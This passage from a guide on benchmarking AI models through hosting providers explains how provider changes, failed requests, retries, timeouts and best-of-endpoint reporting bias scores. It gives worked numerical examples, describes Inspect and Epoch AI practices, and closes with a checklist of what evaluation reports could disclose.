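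Even when an evaluator pins the host, OpenRouter may compress a long conversation before passing it on, so the host may not receive the whole prompt. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an optional record, returned with each response, that lists the host that answered, any failed attempts and any changes to the request. In its example, compression cut a conversation from 42 messages to 30. An evaluator should save this record with the responses. An evaluator who needs only one host can instead call it directly, provided its data terms are acceptable.

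### Catching changes during the run

A pinned host can still update its software during an evaluation. The best way to protect a comparison is to interleave the conditions. With two prompts, this means running both on the first question, then both on the second, and so on, in random order within each pair.

Suppose a change at the host lowers every score by 4 points halfway through, and the model would otherwise score 70% with either prompt. If the evaluator finishes the old prompt before starting the new one, the scores are 70% and 66%. With interleaving, both are 68%, so the comparison is right even though both scores are 2 points too low. Interleaving works less well if the change affects one prompt more than the other, as a new output limit would if one prompt led to longer answers. It also doesn't help when the evaluator compares two models at different hosts, because a change at one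 host affects only one of them.

A small fixed test, repeated during the run, can detect such changes. Questions that the model almost always gets right work best, because a drop in accuracy is easier to notice. The evaluator could choose 40 questions that the model answered correctly in every trial run and expect it to get about 98% right from then on. If the evaluator investigates whenever four or more answers are wrong, just under 1% of checks on a healthy endpoint will lead to an investigation. One check has an 87% chance of detecting a fault that lowers accuracy on these questions to 85%, but only a 14% chance if accuracy falls to 95%.

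At 4 cents a question, each 40-question check costs $1.60, so checking every two hours during a 20-hour run costs about $16. With ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, so the evaluator should repeat a failed check before acting on it. The questions should resemble those in the real evaluation, including some that need long answers and, if the evaluation uses tools, some that need tool calls.

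The evaluator can also look for signs of a changed endpoint in the main run's own data by plotting the number of output tokens, the share of truncated responses and the error rate for each hour. A sudden drop in reasoning length would be a good reason to stop. If the endpoint has changed, the evaluator should discard everything since the last clean check, for all conditions, and run it again. The evaluator should set this rule before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may look for faults only when a result is disappointing.

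### Failed requests

If rate limits block 10% of requests, a model that would score 80% gets 72% when the evaluator counts the failures as wrong. Rate limits usually block questions more or less at random, so the score returns to about 80% if the evaluator leaves the failures out or retries them until they succeed.

As with truncated answers, leaving failures out makes the score too high if they fall mostly on hard questions, as timeouts usually do. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions need short answers, of which the model gets 85% right, and 200 need long ones, of which it gets 60% right. The true score is again 80%. If 100 of the long answers time out, the results are different:

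| Treatment of failures | Rate limits, at random | Timeouts, on long answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Leave out | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Retry until answered | 80.0% | 80.0%, if the retries can finish |

Retrying is usually the best of the three, but it can also bias the score when the failure depends on what the model writes. Suppose a model reasons at length in half of its attempts at a question and briefly in the other half. It is right in 80% of the long attempts and 50% of the short ones, for an average of 65%. If every long attempt times out and the evaluator keeps retrying, only the short attempts count, and the model scores 50%. The solution is to raise the timeout so that the long attempts can finish.

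Retries can also bias scores upward. If an agent tends to crash its test environment when it is on the wrong track, each retry gives it another chance. Inspect's *Handling Errors* warns about this and recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the rest. Inspect records the earlier errors for each sample, which makes the comparison possible.

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error that its retries don't resolve. Many evaluators relax this, for example by allowing errors in up to 10% of samples. Inspect then shows a warning and leaves the failed samples out of the score, even if the evaluator only wanted to keep the evaluation running. The `score_on_error` option instead scores whatever the model had produced before the error.

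Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one right, one wrong, one with an error and one that the grading model could not judge. The accuracy is 1/2. If the error happened while the model being tested was working and `score_on_error` marks that sample wrong, the accuracy becomes 1/3.

Two details of this policy can hide a host's failures. If a question has one correct attempt and one that the grader could not judge, Inspect by default counts the question as fully correct and leaves it out of the total of unscored samples. The evaluator should therefore count failures per attempt, not per question. Inspect also treats an empty response as the model's failure and normally gives it zero. Some hosts return empty responses marked as successful, so the evaluator should check the token counts. If an empty response has no output tokens, the host is probably at fault and the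 evaluator should retry it. An empty response that used all the allowed tokens is a truncated answer.

How to count errors also depends on what is being tested. When Epoch AI compared providers, it counted persistent errors as wrong answers. This makes sense for a test of endpoints, because a customer can't use an answer that never arrives. Epoch AI's published scores describe the model, so it resolves the errors before reporting them. In the rate-limit example, 72% would fairly describe the service and 80% the model.

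It can be hard to tell whether the model or the provider caused a badly formatted answer. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA-Diamond for an answer without the required final line, which is why Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing would give 25%. Counting format errors against the model is reasonable as long as the provider uses the right chat template, because a wrong template can cause the same errors.

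If only a few failures remain, the rule for counting them hardly matters. With 1% of the answers missing, it can change the score by at most 1 point.

### Reporting the best of several endpoints

An evaluator who has tested a model through several providers has to decide which score to publish. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 59 benchmarks into one number per model. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example from different providers or levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of the model's ability.

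The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, because it is usually one that benefited from luck. The table shows the size of this effect when all the endpoints are equally good:

| Endpoints tested | Average excess if each score has a standard error of 2 points | Average excess if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
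| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 15 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

Here the standard error covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. Taking the best score across endpoints favours models with many hosts. If the standard error were 2 points and an evaluator took the best of 15 endpoints for an open-weight model but the only available score for a closed one, the open model would gain 3.5 points.

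There is still a good case for taking the best score, because most hosting faults lower scores and few raise them. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, three endpoints serve it correctly, and faults reduce the other two to 76% and 62%. The average of the five is 75.6%, or 4.4 points too low. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five averages about 81.7%, or 1.7 points too high.

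Evaluators can get most of the benefit without the bias by using separate runs to choose the host and to measure the score. For example, they can run the benchmark once at each of five hosts, pick the one with the highest score, run it four more times there and report only those four runs. The luck that helped the chosen host in the first run doesn't carry over to the new runs.

The case for using the best score is weaker when a fault can raise the score. A host that runs low-effort requests at high reasoning effort will probably improve the "low-effort" score. For a test of refusals or honesty, the highest score may come from the endpoint that changed the model's behaviour most, so the evaluator should use the host closest to a reference deployment.

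Some evaluators unintentionally report their best score. They see a surprisingly low result, suspect the host, switch to another and publish the new score, but never question a surprisingly high one. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, recommends recording each change to an evaluation's procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Switching hosts during an evaluation is such a change, so the report should include both scores.

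### What to report

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI believes the settings differed, but could not find out which ones mattered because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Standards for evaluation reports are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the model's version and any settings that could affect the result, such as the temperature and the prompts. The provider can change a score more than the temperature or the prompts can, so evaluators should state it too.

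The table shows what a full disclosure could look like for an invented evaluation of an open-weight model:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | 61.3%, 95% confidence interval 57.5% to 65.1%; 500 tasks, four runs each |
| Model | Official weights, revision of 3 June 2026 |
| Provider and route | Host A, through an aggregator, pinned, no fallback |
| Endpoint | `host-a/fp8/us` |
| Dates | 2 to 4 December 2026 |
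| Precision | FP8 according to the host; official weights also FP8 |
| Limits | Context window 262,144 tokens; output limit 65,536 tokens |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, temperature 1.0, top_p 0.95, earlier reasoning passed back |
| Software | Versions of the evaluation program and scaffold |
| Errors | 2.1% of requests failed at first; all succeeded within three retries |
| Truncation | 0.4% of responses reached the output limit; counted as wrong |
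| Checks | Parity test passed with a 2-point margin; fixed test passed 10 times out of 10 |
| Other endpoints | Host B tried first and rejected because it cut off long answers |
| Cost | $212, including retries |

Evaluators who don't know an item should write "unknown", especially for precision, which many closed services don't disclose. If the evaluator didn't pin the host, the report should give each provider's score and share of the requests. A benchmark table has room for only the most important details, such as "Host A (FP8), December 2026, high effort, 65,536-token output limit". The rest can go in a linked file.

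These details let other people find the cause of a strange result. A blogger could repeat the experiment on DeepSeek R1's illegible reasoning with a different provider because the original researcher had published the data and code and had used only one provider.

When a published score lacks this information, a reader can ask the evaluator:

- Which company answered the requests, and could an aggregator have switched to another one?
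- Did the models or prompts in the comparison run over the same days?
- Which reasoning effort did the endpoint apply, and do the token counts confirm it?
- What share of requests failed or reached the output limit, and did those count as wrong?
- How many endpoints did the evaluator try, and how did they choose this one?
- Has the same endpoint reproduced a known score for this model?

Readers can answer some of these questions from public logs such as Epoch AI's, which show the token counts and how the program scored each answer.
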